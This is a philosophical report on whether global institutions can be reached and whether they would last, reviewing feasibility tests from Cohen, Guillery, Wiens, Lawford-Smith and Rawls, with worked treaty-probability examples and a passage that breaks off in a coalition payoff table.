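# Feasibility of Global Institutions: Whether They Can Be Reached and Whether They Would Last

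## The difference between reaching an institution and keeping it

A global institution is a set of rules, usually with some body to run it, that applies to states or people across the whole world. Proposals for new ones range from a treaty on a single subject to a world state, a single political authority that can make and enforce binding rules for all of humanity. Critics often dismiss such proposals as infeasible, by which they may mean either that nobody can get to the institution from present conditions or that, once in place, it would fall apart or stop doing its job. Philosophers and sociologists worked out this distinction mainly on domestic examples, especially socialism, but it doesn't depend on the size of the society.

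Proportional representation, where parties win seats in line with their share of the vote, seems hard to reach in Britain but likely to last. Daniel Guillery, in the University College London thesis *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, observes that British citizens could live under it without any dramatic change in their natures. But the present voting system tends to give most seats to the big parties, which have no interest in changing it. With comprehensive central planning of an economy, governments managed to install the institution, but it didn't work as intended. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in *Compass Points* (2006), calls it the classic form in which socialists tried to carry out their principles, and says that its unintended consequences subverted their goals.

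### Cohen's two questions, and other names for them

G. A. Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* (2009) starts from a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and work without bargaining over either, and asks whether a whole society could live like that. Cohen first argues that the differences between a camping trip and a whole society do not make the trip's values any less worth spreading. He then divides feasibility into two questions. The first is whether socialism is "accessible", meaning whether people can reach it from where they are, with the legacy of capitalism and strong political forces in the way. The second is whether it "would work, and be stable" if they were in a position to institute it.

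Cohen pursues only the second question, and he sees two possible reasons for a negative answer. People may be too selfish by nature, or they may be generous enough but lack what he calls social technology, the rules and stimuli that would make generosity run an economy. He thinks the lack of social technology is the main problem. Market prices show producers what is worth making and also give them a selfish motive to make it, and nobody has a well-tried way of keeping the information without the motive. Cohen does think one scheme is worth refining, a market imagined by the political theorist Joseph Carens in which people seek high earnings out of duty and taxes then equalize everyone's income. These problems bear on whether socialism would last, as does Cohen's further point that the working of a socialist society might either strengthen or wear away the communal preferences it needs.

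Cohen adds that the forces that prevent socialism from being installed might also keep it from working. Whether an institution can be reached and whether it would last are distinct questions, but the same fact can bear on both.

Wright judges a proposed institution by three criteria: desirability, viability and achievability. A viable institution would keep producing the results that motivated the proposal. An achievable institution is one that people could bring about, given the power of its supporters and opponents and the way social conditions develop. Viability depends on the institution's surroundings. Wright's example is a generous unconditional basic income, which might work in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective obligation but fail in an atomistic, consumerist one.

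He also nests the criteria, so that the achievable alternatives are a subset of the viable ones. In a diagram from the slides for his Berkeley talk on emancipatory social science, nonviable alternatives drop out before achievability is considered. This order is sensible for someone choosing a goal, but it works less well as a classification because it has no place for institutions that people can reach but cannot keep, such as Wright's own example of central planning.

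The philosopher Norman Daniels made a similar distinction in a talk at University College London in March 2014, which Guillery reports and criticizes at length. Daniels used "achievability" for whether people can bring a proposal about now, and "sustainability" for whether human beings as they are could keep it up. Guillery treats all three pairs of terms as close equivalents, which is right for most purposes.

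From here on, *reachability* means whether agents can bring an institution about from present conditions. *Stability* means whether the institution, once in place, would persist and recover from small disturbances. *Feasibility* means both. Wright's *viability* requires somewhat more than stability, because an institution can persist after it has stopped serving its purpose. This report uses *viability* only where that difference matters.

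### Institutions, equilibria and constraints

This report uses "institution" broadly to mean any lasting set of rules that shapes what people or states do, such as an electoral system, a court or a treaty organization. In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states accept on one subject, such as trade in a region. It may or may not have an organization to administer it.

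An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Where everybody drives on the left, no driver does better by moving to the right, so the rule needs little policing. Stability also requires that the arrangement recover when a few parties stray. The political philosopher John Rawls likewise defined stability by the return to equilibrium. A pencil balanced on its tip is in an unstable equilibrium, because the slightest push makes it fall.

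Constraints are facts that limit what people can bring about or keep going. In *Justice and Feasibility*, Pablo Gilabert (2017) divides them into hard and soft. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome impossible. In his example, no amount of solidarity would let a strike give every worker in a nation a salary above the national average at the same time. Soft constraints are economic, political and cultural, and they make success more or less likely without guaranteeing it or ruling it out. Organizers will find it easier to unionize workers in a solidaristic culture than in a competitive, individualist one, but they can succeed in both.

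Nearly everything that stands in the way of a global institution is soft in this sense, but that doesn't mean enough effort will always remove it. David Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that there are hard limits on the economic, institutional and cultural resources people can obtain, even if nobody can say exactly where those limits are. Guillery thinks any single line between hard and soft is somewhat arbitrary. Wright, on the other hand, points out that social limits depend partly on what people believe about them. A widespread belief that some reform is impossible helps to make it so, which is not true of physical limits such as the limit on speed. The disagreement is less sharp than it looks, because a soft constraint that responds to belief can still outlast everyone now trying to change it.

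### Why the two properties are separate

It is easy to see how an institution could be reachable and unstable, but harder to see how one could be stable and unreachable. If the facts prevent an institution from existing, what does it mean to say that it would last?

Guillery answers that the claim is counterfactual and makes sense only in some cases. If the facts rule out the institution itself, there is no situation in which those facts hold and the institution is already running, so the question of its stability has no answer. But the facts may rule out only reaching it. His example is anarchism, a society without a state. Human nature as it stands might prevent people from ever dismantling the state, yet be perfectly consistent with life in a stateless society that already existed. Similarly, party interest might prevent Britain from adopting proportional representation, yet be consistent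 with keeping it if it were already in place.

This gives four combinations. Most of the examples below are Guillery's or adapted from his.

| | Would be stable | Would not be stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | The abolition of slavery, where people can abolish it and no relapse follows | The abolition of slavery, where people can abolish it but slave-holding institutions tend to come back; central planning, if the test is Wright's viability |
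| **Not reachable** | A settlement on another habitable planet, given present science; proportional representation in Britain, given the interests of the big parties | A practice that needs more altruism than people have, if the same shortage also stops them from adopting it |

The entries are deliberately conditional. Guillery's main thesis is that the question "is it feasible?" usually has no definite answer until one says which facts are to stay as they are and which may change. Proportional representation in Britain is out of reach if the current parties and voting rules stay the same, but within reach if they can change and only the deeper facts about human beings are held constant. The same institution can therefore belong in different boxes of the table, depending on which facts are held constant.

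Guillery also raises a complication in a footnote that could collapse the table's two questions into one. Instead of asking whether people can reach an institution O and whether O would last, one could ask only whether people can reach *stable O*. Stability then becomes part of what people are trying to reach, and only reachability remains to be tested.

The restatement is correct, and it brings out a requirement that two separate checks can miss. On Guillery's account, an institution is feasible only if there is a possible course of events in which people bring it about and *that same institution* then lasts. Suppose a treaty could win enough signatures if it had no inspectors, and would hold if it had them. A different version of the treaty passes each half of the test, but there may be no version that passes both. Guillery still keeps the two questions apart, because people who ask about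 feasibility usually want both answers. That seems the better practice, since a reformer who learns only that "stable O is out of reach" doesn't know whether to look for allies or redesign the institution.

### Does stability belong to feasibility at all?

Wiens says that feasibility does not require stability. A person can balance a spinning top on its point, so doing so is feasible, even though a nudge will knock it over. If feasibility required stability, balancing the top would be infeasible, which is absurd. He concludes that stability is best thought of as a property that people may want their target to have but typically leave unstated.

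Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. This seems to require only that it can be reached, but according to Guillery they also argue that reaching an outcome nobody can maintain hardly seems like reaching it. Guillery accepts both usages. People can correctly call it feasible to balance a top, even if it will soon fall, and can also correctly call communism infeasible because they think human nature would make it collapse.

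One of the quotations that Wiens gives as typical uses of "feasible" supports Guillery here. President Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria said that 2017 was not feasible for the take-off of a continental free trade regime, because conditions in Africa would not be conducive to its "smooth operation". Wiens quotes him to show that economic and institutional limits count as constraints, but Jonathan's stated reason was about how the regime would run after its launch. One politician's remark doesn't settle what the word means, but it does suggest that people easily move from asking whether an institution can be launched to asking how it would run.

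There is some reason to include stability in the test of an institution's feasibility, as the definition above does. Most institutions exist to do something over a period of years, whereas balancing a top is complete the moment it succeeds. A court that dissolved after its opening ceremony would have achieved nothing that people want from a court. Using Wiens's vocabulary instead loses very little, since he can write the required duration into the target, as in Guillery's "stable O", and reach the same verdict.

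One advantage of his vocabulary is that it leaves room for institutions that are worth having even if they don't last. It would be odd to reject a ceasefire as infeasible if it would save lives for six months before breaking down. How long an institution has to last depends on its purpose, so someone has to specify the required duration before the stability test can begin.

### What the distinction implies about justice

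According to Guillery's report of the talk, Daniels wanted the distinction to help explain why infeasibility sometimes makes people withdraw a claim about justice and sometimes does not. If an institution treats someone in a racist way and nobody can change the institution, we still call it unjust. But if very altruistic people would avoid a certain practice, and people in general are far less altruistic, we may reasonably conclude that justice cannot require people in general to avoid it.

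Daniels explains the difference between the two cases by distinguishing two kinds of infeasibility. Just treatment by the racist institution is unachievable at present, but human beings could sustain it. They could not sustain the altruistic practice. Of the two, he argues, only unsustainability defeats a claim of justice. If he is right, the lack of any route to a fair world order would be no defence of the present one, but proof that a fair order could not last would defeat the claim that justice requires it.

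One of Guillery's objections follows from his main thesis. Whether people could sustain a practice, like whether they could achieve it, depends on what one holds constant. With motives held exactly as they are, temptation might undo a practice that would survive if motives were allowed to shift over a few generations. Daniels presumably doesn't want to say that justice can never require anything present motives would undermine, or that only strict impossibility can rule out a requirement. He has to pick a point in between, and the distinction between achieving and sustaining doesn't determine where it is.

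Deep facts about human nature can prevent people from reaching an institution, and shallow, temporary facts can bring it down. Guillery therefore also denies that sustainability is about human nature and achievability about current circumstances.

Guillery also gives examples of an unsustainable goal that is required and a sustainable one that isn't. In the discussion after the talk, Riz Mokal asked whether sustainability is needed at all. Suppose people can abolish slavery but tend to slip back into it over the long run. Guillery thinks justice would still require them to abolish it, and to do so again if it returned and they were able to. Now suppose a settlement on another habitable planet would be sustainable. Nobody can have an all-things-considered duty to found one tomorrow, because doing so is unachievable.

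The slavery case seems decisive against the claim that unsustainability always defeats a requirement of justice. The planet case is weaker, because Daniels could say that he was never talking about duties to act by a certain date. Guillery anticipates this reply and notes that "what justice requires" may mean either what people must do or what a state of affairs must be like to count as just. In the second sense, Daniels could well be right that unachievability is irrelevant, but Guillery asks why sustainability should then matter either.

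A further difficulty is that Daniels's two examples differ in two respects. Reforming the racist institution is unachievable, and the claim about it is a verdict on an institution, whereas the altruistic practice is unsustainable, and the claim about it is a demand on people's conduct. So our different reactions may come from the kind of claim rather than the kind of infeasibility. Later work leans this way. The encyclopedia entry *Feasibility and social justice* defends a "qualified constraint view", which holds that there are irreducibly different kinds of claim about what justice requires, and that whether feasibility constrains a claim depends on its kind. Daniels's verdict on the racist institution does not depend on this comparison. Anca Gheaus (2013), in *The Feasibility Constraint on the Concept of Justice*, argues independently that a situation can be unjust even if we cannot fix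 it, and that being willing to say so gives people something to aim at.

Gilabert gives the distinction a more modest role. In a 2008 article on global justice and poverty relief, as Guillery summarizes it, he held that stability should constrain the design of institutions, while reachability should constrain the process of reform that leads to them. On this view, someone designing a world tax authority would ask whether it could last, while someone campaigning for it would ask which steps are possible now. Guillery agrees that stability need not constrain reform, since a one-off step does not have to be sustainable, but sees no reason to exempt design from reachability. A plan for an institution that nobody could ever reach is useless for many purposes, however well the institution would run.

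Scholars still disagree about how far the design of institutions may go beyond what anyone knows how to achieve. Wright gives two reasons for working out viable institutions before they can be achieved. If conditions change unexpectedly, people with a worked-out design will be better placed to use the opening, and a credible design can itself change beliefs about what is possible. Gilabert goes further and argues that where the constraints are soft, there can be duties to expand what people are able to do over time. Wiens, however, argues that we cannot reasonably expect long-term ideals to guide reform towards the best feasible states of affairs, and he would have philosophers study actual social failures instead. Guillery is closer to Wright, accepting that a design that assumes large changes in the world can serve as a goal, but cautioning that it is probably wrong as a proposal to implement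 immediately.

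## Tests of whether an institution can be reached

Calling a design a reasonable long-term goal doesn't settle whether anyone could reach it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, mostly since the late 1990s. They usually had one person or one government in mind, so the tests need some adjustment to fit an institution that depends on many states.

### The binary and scalar tests

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests. Under the binary test, an outcome is infeasible if bringing it about would conflict with a hard constraint, and all other outcomes pass. The scalar test measures how likely success is, given the soft constraints.

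Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts both tests into formulas, in which P(O | A) is the probability of an outcome O if someone performs an action A:

- Binary: O is feasible if and only if P(O | A) > 0 for at least one action A that is open to some agent.
- Scalar: the feasibility of O equals P(O | the best action open to any agent).

The scalar formula uses the best action for the same reason that we would judge how breakable a window is by throwing a brick at it rather than staring at it. Lawford-Smith's main example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot. A fruit-pickers' union could easily bring in the harvest, while a lone picker almost certainly could not. Unless the lone picker's chance is exactly zero, both cases pass the binary test, but the scalar test rates the union's harvest as far more feasible.

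Some hard constraints are temporary or apply only to one agent. A budget has an absolute limit this year, and someone who doesn't know Portuguese can't speak it today, though she can enrol in a class. A feasibility claim therefore needs a date and an agent. The timeless constraints exclude very little that anyone seriously proposes, and a world court or a global tax authority would easily satisfy them. Lawford-Smith makes the binary test weak on purpose, because a stricter one might rule out very good outcomes by mistake, and expects to rely mostly on the scalar test.

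A low score on the scalar test isn't enough reason to reject a proposal. Gilabert imagines strikers choosing between demanding a 20% raise, which will probably fail, and demanding 10%, which will probably succeed. If they are very poor, they should settle for 10%, but workers who could manage without a raise might reasonably try for 20%.

Lawford-Smith's scalar test assumes that the agent tries. It counts other people's unwillingness as a soft constraint but not the agent's own, since otherwise agents could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Wiens and Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, both object that this exemption lets a moral concern shape what should be a descriptive test. Wiens also thinks that it departs from ordinary usage. He quotes Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, who said in 2012 that India could not feasibly do more about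 climate change than make voluntary reductions, because of the likely constraints on growth. Ghosh was treating his own government's reluctance to give up growth as a limit on what was feasible.

Lawford-Smith's rule has some merit for international agreements, because each government is deciding its own conduct and predicting everyone else's. Under the rule, the Indian government should ignore its own reluctance when judging whether an agreement can be reached, while every other government should take India's reluctance into account.

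### The chance of success if one tries

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, had already proposed making the attempt part of the test, suggesting that feasibility is a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". In their first case, someone with no medical training could, by extraordinary luck, make the exact movements a brain operation requires. The operation is possible for that person but surely not feasible, so feasibility must be more than possibility. In the second, a lazy father will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. He could still go, so feasibility can't be the same as likelihood either. Their test gives the right answer in both cases, because the untrained person would probably fail if they tried and the father would probably succeed.

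The word "reasonable" implies a cut-off, and Gilabert advises against fixing one. Two options above the cut-off would both count simply as feasible, even if one were much more likely to succeed than the other. An agent may also have a duty to attempt something whose chance of success is far below any sensible cut-off. In Gilabert's example, a psychopath will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You should obviously draw a card, even though the chance of success is only 1 in 52.

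A more serious difficulty is that some agents cannot try. In Gilabert's example, Pedro sees a spider about to attack his helpless friend. He would easily brush it aside if he decided to, but his arachnophobia may leave him unable to decide. Under the conditional test, saving the friend is feasible for him, which seems wrong. Gilabert therefore also requires that the agent be able to try, and he divides the process into forming the decision, carrying it out and getting the result. The division is useful in politics, where a government might be able to run an inspection system but have a coalition that would collapse before the cabinet could approve one.

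This leaves the problem of distinguishing an inability to try from unwillingness. Zofia Stemplowska proposes that an action is feasible if some conceivable incentive would get the agent to try and the agent would then be likely to succeed. Guillery replies in a later article, *The Concept of Feasibility*, that a stubborn person might be so committed to a project that no incentive would get them to drop it, even though they could easily do so if they wanted to.

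### Saying what stays fixed

Guillery takes these conflicting intuitions as further support for his main thesis, since we sometimes hold a person's motives fixed and sometimes let them vary. Under his definition, once we have chosen which facts to hold fixed, an outcome is feasible for an agent if it is possible, given those facts, for the agent to bring it about "safely and competently" through intentional action.

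Competence means that success would depend enough on the agent's skill, which excludes the untrained surgeon. Safety means that success would not easily have turned into failure. Guillery's example is Ella, a skilled darts player with a brick wall between her and the board. A small landslide might push a rock into just the right place for her to climb it and throw over the wall. Her throw would show skill, but it would depend on a freak accident, so hitting the bullseye isn't feasible for her. A treaty that could pass only if several hostile governments happened to fall in the same month would be infeasible for the same reason.

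Guillery gives no general rule for which facts to hold fixed, but describes a small party that wants participatory democracy, a system in which citizens take part directly in decisions. If the party is deciding whether to try to assemble a parliamentary majority, it should probably take public opinion and the electoral system as they are. If it is deciding whether to campaign for a change in public opinion, it would be absurd to hold public opinion fixed. This suggests a working rule of holding fixed whatever the action could not change in the time available. For example, the present governments are fixed for a diplomat preparing for a conference next month, but not for a movement with a thirty-year plan.

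Requiring people to list the facts they rely on at least lets their opponents argue about whether those facts will last. People could still choose facts to get the verdict they want, but they already do so without saying which facts they have chosen.

### The feasibility frontier

Wiens adapts an economic concept, the production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. He adds technology, institutional capacity and motivation to these inputs, and asks which states of affairs people could produce with all of them.

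A reform's inputs must all be available at the same time. Suppose a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million, though Wiens admits that nobody can measure motivation in units. A society might be able to get each of these separately but not all of them at once, because getting one uses up what it needs for another. Likewise, a proposed world body might need a secretariat, an inspectorate and a fund. Governments could support any one of these on its own, but the three would compete for the same money and legislative time.

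The stock of resources can also change. People can convert one kind into another, or invest political will now in reforms that make later cooperation easier. To handle this, Wiens uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete way that things might go. He describes a world by its resources, the ways of converting them, the causal processes by which people put them to use, and the social arrangements that result. He then narrows the set in two steps:

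1. Keep the worlds whose resources people could obtain from the actual stock by the actual means of conversion.
2. Of these, keep the worlds whose causal processes are consistent with those of the actual world.

A state of affairs is feasible only if it occurs in at least one of the remaining worlds, that is, in some possible future of the actual world.

Wiens offers this only as a necessary condition. It could not be sufficient because, as Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue*, there is an accessible world in which he wins ten lotteries in a day. Guillery objects that if the test allows only one round of conversions, it excludes reforms that need two easy steps, but if it allows any number, almost everything passes, including proportional representation in Britain, which is surely out of reach in some sense.

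Silva objects that resources belong to particular agents rather than to the world. A campaign group may need years and a lot of money to advance an American healthcare bill, whereas a senator need only vote for it. Silva also complains that on Wiens's view a cook could not call a chocolate cake feasible without checking that she could make all her other favourite dishes on the same day. This complaint isn't entirely fair, since the inputs in Wiens's numerical example all belong to a single target. The point about ownership is stronger, and it matters a lot for global institutions. The world may have ample means to build one, but separate governments control them and nobody can spend them all.

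### When no single agent can do it

Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent if it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members, as a union does and an uncoordinated collection of people does not. She finds cases like global carbon neutrality the hardest. It is possible, because every country could take steps that would achieve it if the others did the same. But she denies that it is feasible, because calling it feasible would ignore the difficulty of collective action.

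Her binary formula does not obviously support this denial, because if one country goes carbon neutral, there is still a nonzero chance that all the others will follow. The scalar score from the position of a single country does support it, since that score may be very low.

Brennan and Southwood warn in a footnote that the word "we" can change its reference in the middle of an argument. "We could set up a world tax authority" may be true if "we" means all governments acting together, but it doesn't follow that "we" ought to do so if "we" now means the citizens of one country. Southwood adds that even if every member of a group can do its part, that doesn't settle whether they can work together. He also notes that some institutions may develop without anyone creating them. He suggests that the only realistic route to democracy in Equatorial Guinea might be a gradual evolution that no person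 or group directs. Tests that require an agent with a plan will miss such routes.

A treaty that requires several states to join can be unlikely to take effect even when each state is likely to join. Suppose that five states must all join, and that each does so with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Independence is a strong assumption. In every row of this table each state, taken alone, still joins with probability 0.8.

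| How the decisions are related | Chance that all five join |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 |
| Relations are good with probability 0.75, and then each state joins with probability 0.95; otherwise each joins with probability 0.35 | 0.58 |
| All five always make the same decision | 0.80 |
| Exactly one state always stays out, and each is equally likely to be the one | 0 |

So if a forecaster knows only the individual probabilities, the treaty's chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The forecaster also needs to know how each state will respond to the others. If the first state joins with probability 0.8 and each of the other four joins with probability 0.95 once the earlier ones have joined, the treaty has about a 0.65 chance of success. But states may prefer to stay outside and benefit from what the others contribute. If the probabilities fall from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4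 as more states join, the chance is only about 0.07.

Fear, as well as selfishness, can keep states out. Wiens, drawing on work by Aaron James, observes that morally motivated agents may not try to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. He thinks the breakdown of international economic cooperation between the two world wars was probably such a case. In what game theorists call a coordination game, each party would join if it expected the others to join. A credible promise to join from one state can then lead others to join as well.

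The conditional tests give different figures for the same treaty. If one of the five states asks what it can achieve, it takes its own joining as given, and the chance that the other four join is about 0.41 if their decisions are independent. If it could raise each of their probabilities to 0.9, for example by sharing costs, the chance would be about 0.66, which is the scalar score if no other action would work better. If a common council had the power to commit all five states, the chance of success given that the council tried might be close to 1.

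These figures have different uses, which fits the argument of Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, that people make feasibility judgments for several purposes, including prediction, comparison and assigning blame. A forecaster should use 0.33. A critic of a state that refused to join should start from 0.41, because the state can cite the other states' reluctance as an excuse, but not its own. Southwood argues instead, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, that feasibility claims have a single role, which is to settle which actions are worth deliberating about. They do have that role, but a government that has already decided to consider a treaty still has to compare the treaty's chances with those of the alternatives.

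The probabilities of the steps in a transition path multiply in the same way. Four steps that each have a 0.7 chance of success lead to the goal about 24% of the time. For an even chance of reaching it, each step would need a probability of about 0.84. The calculation requires the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones have succeeded*, which is easy to misjudge because an early success may win allies for the next step or provoke organized opposition.

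Reformers can improve these odds by redesigning the path. If each of five states agrees independently with probability 0.8, requiring any four of them instead of all five raises the chance of success from 0.33 to about 0.74. However, a treaty may be worthless without one particular member. Adding a second, independent path of four steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success, raises the chance of reaching the goal from 0.24 to about 0.42. The gain is smaller if both paths depend on the same legislature.

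### The moral costs of the path

The tests so far don't distinguish reaching an institution through elections from reaching it through a massacre. Juha Räikkä held in a 1998 article on the feasibility condition in political theory that the moral costs of changing over to an institution count towards its feasibility. Allen Buchanan similarly said in his 2004 book on the moral foundations of international law that an ideal should be *morally accessible*, meaning that people can get to it from present institutions without unacceptable moral costs.

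Southwood replies that whether an option is feasible and whether it would be terribly costly seem to be different questions. There is no point in deliberating about an infeasible option, but a very costly one may still deserve consideration if all the alternatives are worse. He also suspects that the definition is circular, because "achievable without undue costs" already relies on a notion of what is achievable. Wiens draws the same distinction. If people could reach greater equality only by authoritarian means, he would call it feasible but undesirable, and we could then see which of the two judgments our conclusion depended on.

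Feasibility is worth keeping separate from moral acceptability, because a person who hears only that a reform is "infeasible" can't tell whether to look for another route or to reconsider what they would sacrifice for it. Räikkä and Buchanan could accept this separation with little change to their views, since a moral condition can be made part of the goal. According to Guillery, people who call anarchism infeasible usually mean that nobody could have it together with peace or distributive justice. Similarly, one can ask whether people can reach *the institution by acceptable means*, which is a descriptive question once someone has said which means are acceptable.

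### Duties to enlarge what people can reach

Gilabert calls duties to expand what people are able to do "dynamic duties". A state that lacks the trained officials to take part in a global tax system might have a duty to train them, even though it has no duty to join this year.

Wiens answers that such duties make no sense on his account. If any series of steps leads from here to the target, however long, the target is already accessible, and if none does, nothing we do will make it accessible. The disagreement seems largely verbal. Lawford-Smith distinguishes what agents can do now from what they could become able to do. For example, someone who can't speak Portuguese now could learn it by enrolling in a class. Wiens can describe enrolling as the first step to an outcome that is already feasible, and Gilabert can describe it as making the outcome feasible, but both would tell her to enrol.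 Gilabert's wording has an advantage when the question is one of degree, since there can be good reason to raise the chance of a reform from 0.05 to 0.3 even if it was never strictly out of reach.

### Distant ideals as targets

Wiens mentions a passage in which Gilabert speaks of a horizon of five hundred years or more for these duties. Wiens rejects what he calls the Target View, which holds that a political ideal gives reformers their long-term goal, and he lists A. John Simmons among its many supporters. Simmons argues in a 2010 article on ideal and nonideal theory that reformers need to know their final goal to judge a step, because a change that makes things better today may put that goal further away.

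The argument against the Target View considers two cases. If the ideal world lies beyond the feasibility frontier, its history starts from conditions unlike ours, and we have no reason to expect the best future open to us to resemble it. If the ideal lies within the frontier, it is the right target, but we may adopt it only after showing that it is probably feasible. Wiens thinks nobody can show this for a radical change beyond the medium term, because too many variables interact and early choices can permanently close off later ones.

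Getting as close as possible to the ideal doesn't solve the problem either. Wiens appeals to the theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If one condition of the best outcome can't be met, the best available outcome may not meet the others. Suppose the ideal is a strong world executive answerable to an elected world parliament. If the parliament is out of reach, building the executive alone might be worse than building neither.

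Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), compares the search for justice to climbing in rugged country. Someone who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak, which partly supports Simmons's argument. But we know much more about societies like our own than about very different ones, so reformers who pursue the ideal may have to give up improvements they are fairly sure of.

The dispute depends on how quickly our knowledge fades with distance and how often an early step closes off later ones. Wiens is persuasive about the first, especially for global institutions, which have few precedents from which to estimate anything. But his point about early choices is also a reason to consider the long run, because a modest reform can lock in a bad arrangement just as an ambitious one can. A distant ideal may still help us spot that risk, even if it is too uncertain to justify large sacrifices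 now. That would favour first steps that are worth taking for their own sake and that later governments can revise, such as a treaty with a fixed date for renegotiation.

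## Tests of whether an institution would last

A treaty that its members plan to renegotiate after ten years has to last only ten years. But in that time, one member may cheat, another may change governments, and a third may decide it would be better off outside the treaty. Whether the treaty is stable depends on which of these events it would survive and on what counts as surviving.

### What "stable" can mean

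A treaty that limits the catch in a shared sea can be stable in a weak or a strong sense. In the weakest sense, it is stable if it is still in force decades later, though that may only show that nothing has tested it. In a stronger sense, it is stable if members return to their quotas after one of them has overfished for a season. Even then, the quotas may be so generous that the fish run out, so judging the treaty's viability in Wright's sense also means checking whether it still protects the fish. Members may keep to their quotas because they think them fair, or only because they fear the patrol boats, in which case they may overfish if the boats ever have to go elsewhere.

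Guillery found little discussion of stability in the literature and starts from the definition in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999). A system is in equilibrium when its state will persist as long as nothing outside disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a departure from it triggers forces inside the system that push it back, unless the outside shock is too great. Since something is always disturbing a society, Rawls requires only practical stability, which means that after normal disturbances the society returns to its equilibrium within a reasonable time, or at least stays close to it.

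To apply this definition, one has to specify what belongs to the system, which states it can be in and how one state leads to another. Where the boundary is drawn can decide whether a treaty counts as stable. Suppose that a country outside the fishing treaty builds a large fleet, and the members give up their quotas in response. If the system consists of the members alone, the treaty may have been stable and met too great a shock, but if it includes every country that fishes the sea, the treaty was unstable. The wider boundary is usually better for judging a global institution, because a reformer needs to know whether the institution would survive the actions of countries that refuse to join.

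Guillery drops Rawls's requirement that the departure itself cause the return. On his view, an outcome is stable if a return follows each small departure, whatever the cause. He also treats stability as a matter of degree, so an arrangement that lasts for decades is more stable than one that lasts a day. This is probably a better definition, but Rawls's is more useful for testing a proposal, because a proposed institution has no record of recoveries to examine. The only evidence that it would recover is some mechanism that would bring it back. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith offer no alternative definition, since their formal account covers only reachability.

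### Stability for the right reasons

In "Justice as Fairness," the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks that people comply with a scheme of cooperation willingly and more or less regularly, and that something prevent further violations when some occur. Willingness matters because a fair scheme is not automatically an equilibrium. Everyone may be better off if all comply than if nobody does, but each person may do even better by leaving the work to others.

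Rawls sees fear as a second source of instability, after this temptation. Fear can lead people to cheat first to protect themselves, just as it can keep states from joining an agreement. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign as the remedy. If everybody believes that the sovereign will punish offenders, nobody is tempted to cheat or has reason to fear that others will. Rawls argues that a shared sense of justice can have the same effect, if people know that others share it. He expects it to grow stronger with time, up to some limit, because people who see others deliberately doing their part come to trust them and become more willing to do their own.

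Rawls later changed the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, *A Theory of Justice* relied on a match between people's views about justice and what they value, but by the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993) he had found an inconsistency that required a new account. Free societies contain many religions and philosophies, so their stability can't depend on agreement about any one of them. Rawls instead based stability on an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same political principles for their own reasons. Without one, a society has only a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it can't get more.

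Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, applies this contrast to international relations. Peace between states, as he defines them, is at best a *modus vivendi* that lasts while their forces happen to balance. Peace among liberal and decent peoples could be stable for the right reasons, meaning that they keep the rules partly out of allegiance to the rules themselves. (Decent peoples are not liberal, but they respect human rights and consult their citizens.) This allegiance would develop through a process Rawls calls moral learning. As peoples honour the rules over time and see that the others intend to do the same, they grow to trust one another and come to accept as an ideal the rules they first accepted for their own advantage. He compares this to toleration, which people accepted reluctantly at first.

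An agreement backed by its members' allegiance could survive one member becoming strong enough to profit from breaking it, but a *modus vivendi* could not. The two look much alike from outside until that happens. Rawls concedes that history has to bear out his conjecture, and that a single powerful state bent on expansion can keep the cycle of war and preparation for war going. Peoples who were loyal to the rules would still need institutions to restrain a state that wasn't. It would therefore be imprudent to design a global institution that needs allegiance from its first day. A more cautious designer would ask whether the institution could last among members who care only about their own advantage.

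### Would a member gain by leaving?

States have no sovereign above them, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. Its members must gain more by staying and complying than by leaving or cheating. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies such agreements with two models, one of how many states sign and one of whether they keep cooperating in repeated play.

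The usual test of participation comes from research on cartels. In a 1983 article on collusive price leadership, Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors treated a cartel as stable if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists call these conditions internal and external stability.

Suppose each of ten states can cut its pollution by one unit. The cut costs that state 3.5 and brings every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone loses 2.5, so it doesn't cut. The members of a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. If a treaty has *k* members and they all cut, each gets *k* − 3.5, so they will cut only if there are at least four of them.

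| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | none left | none left |

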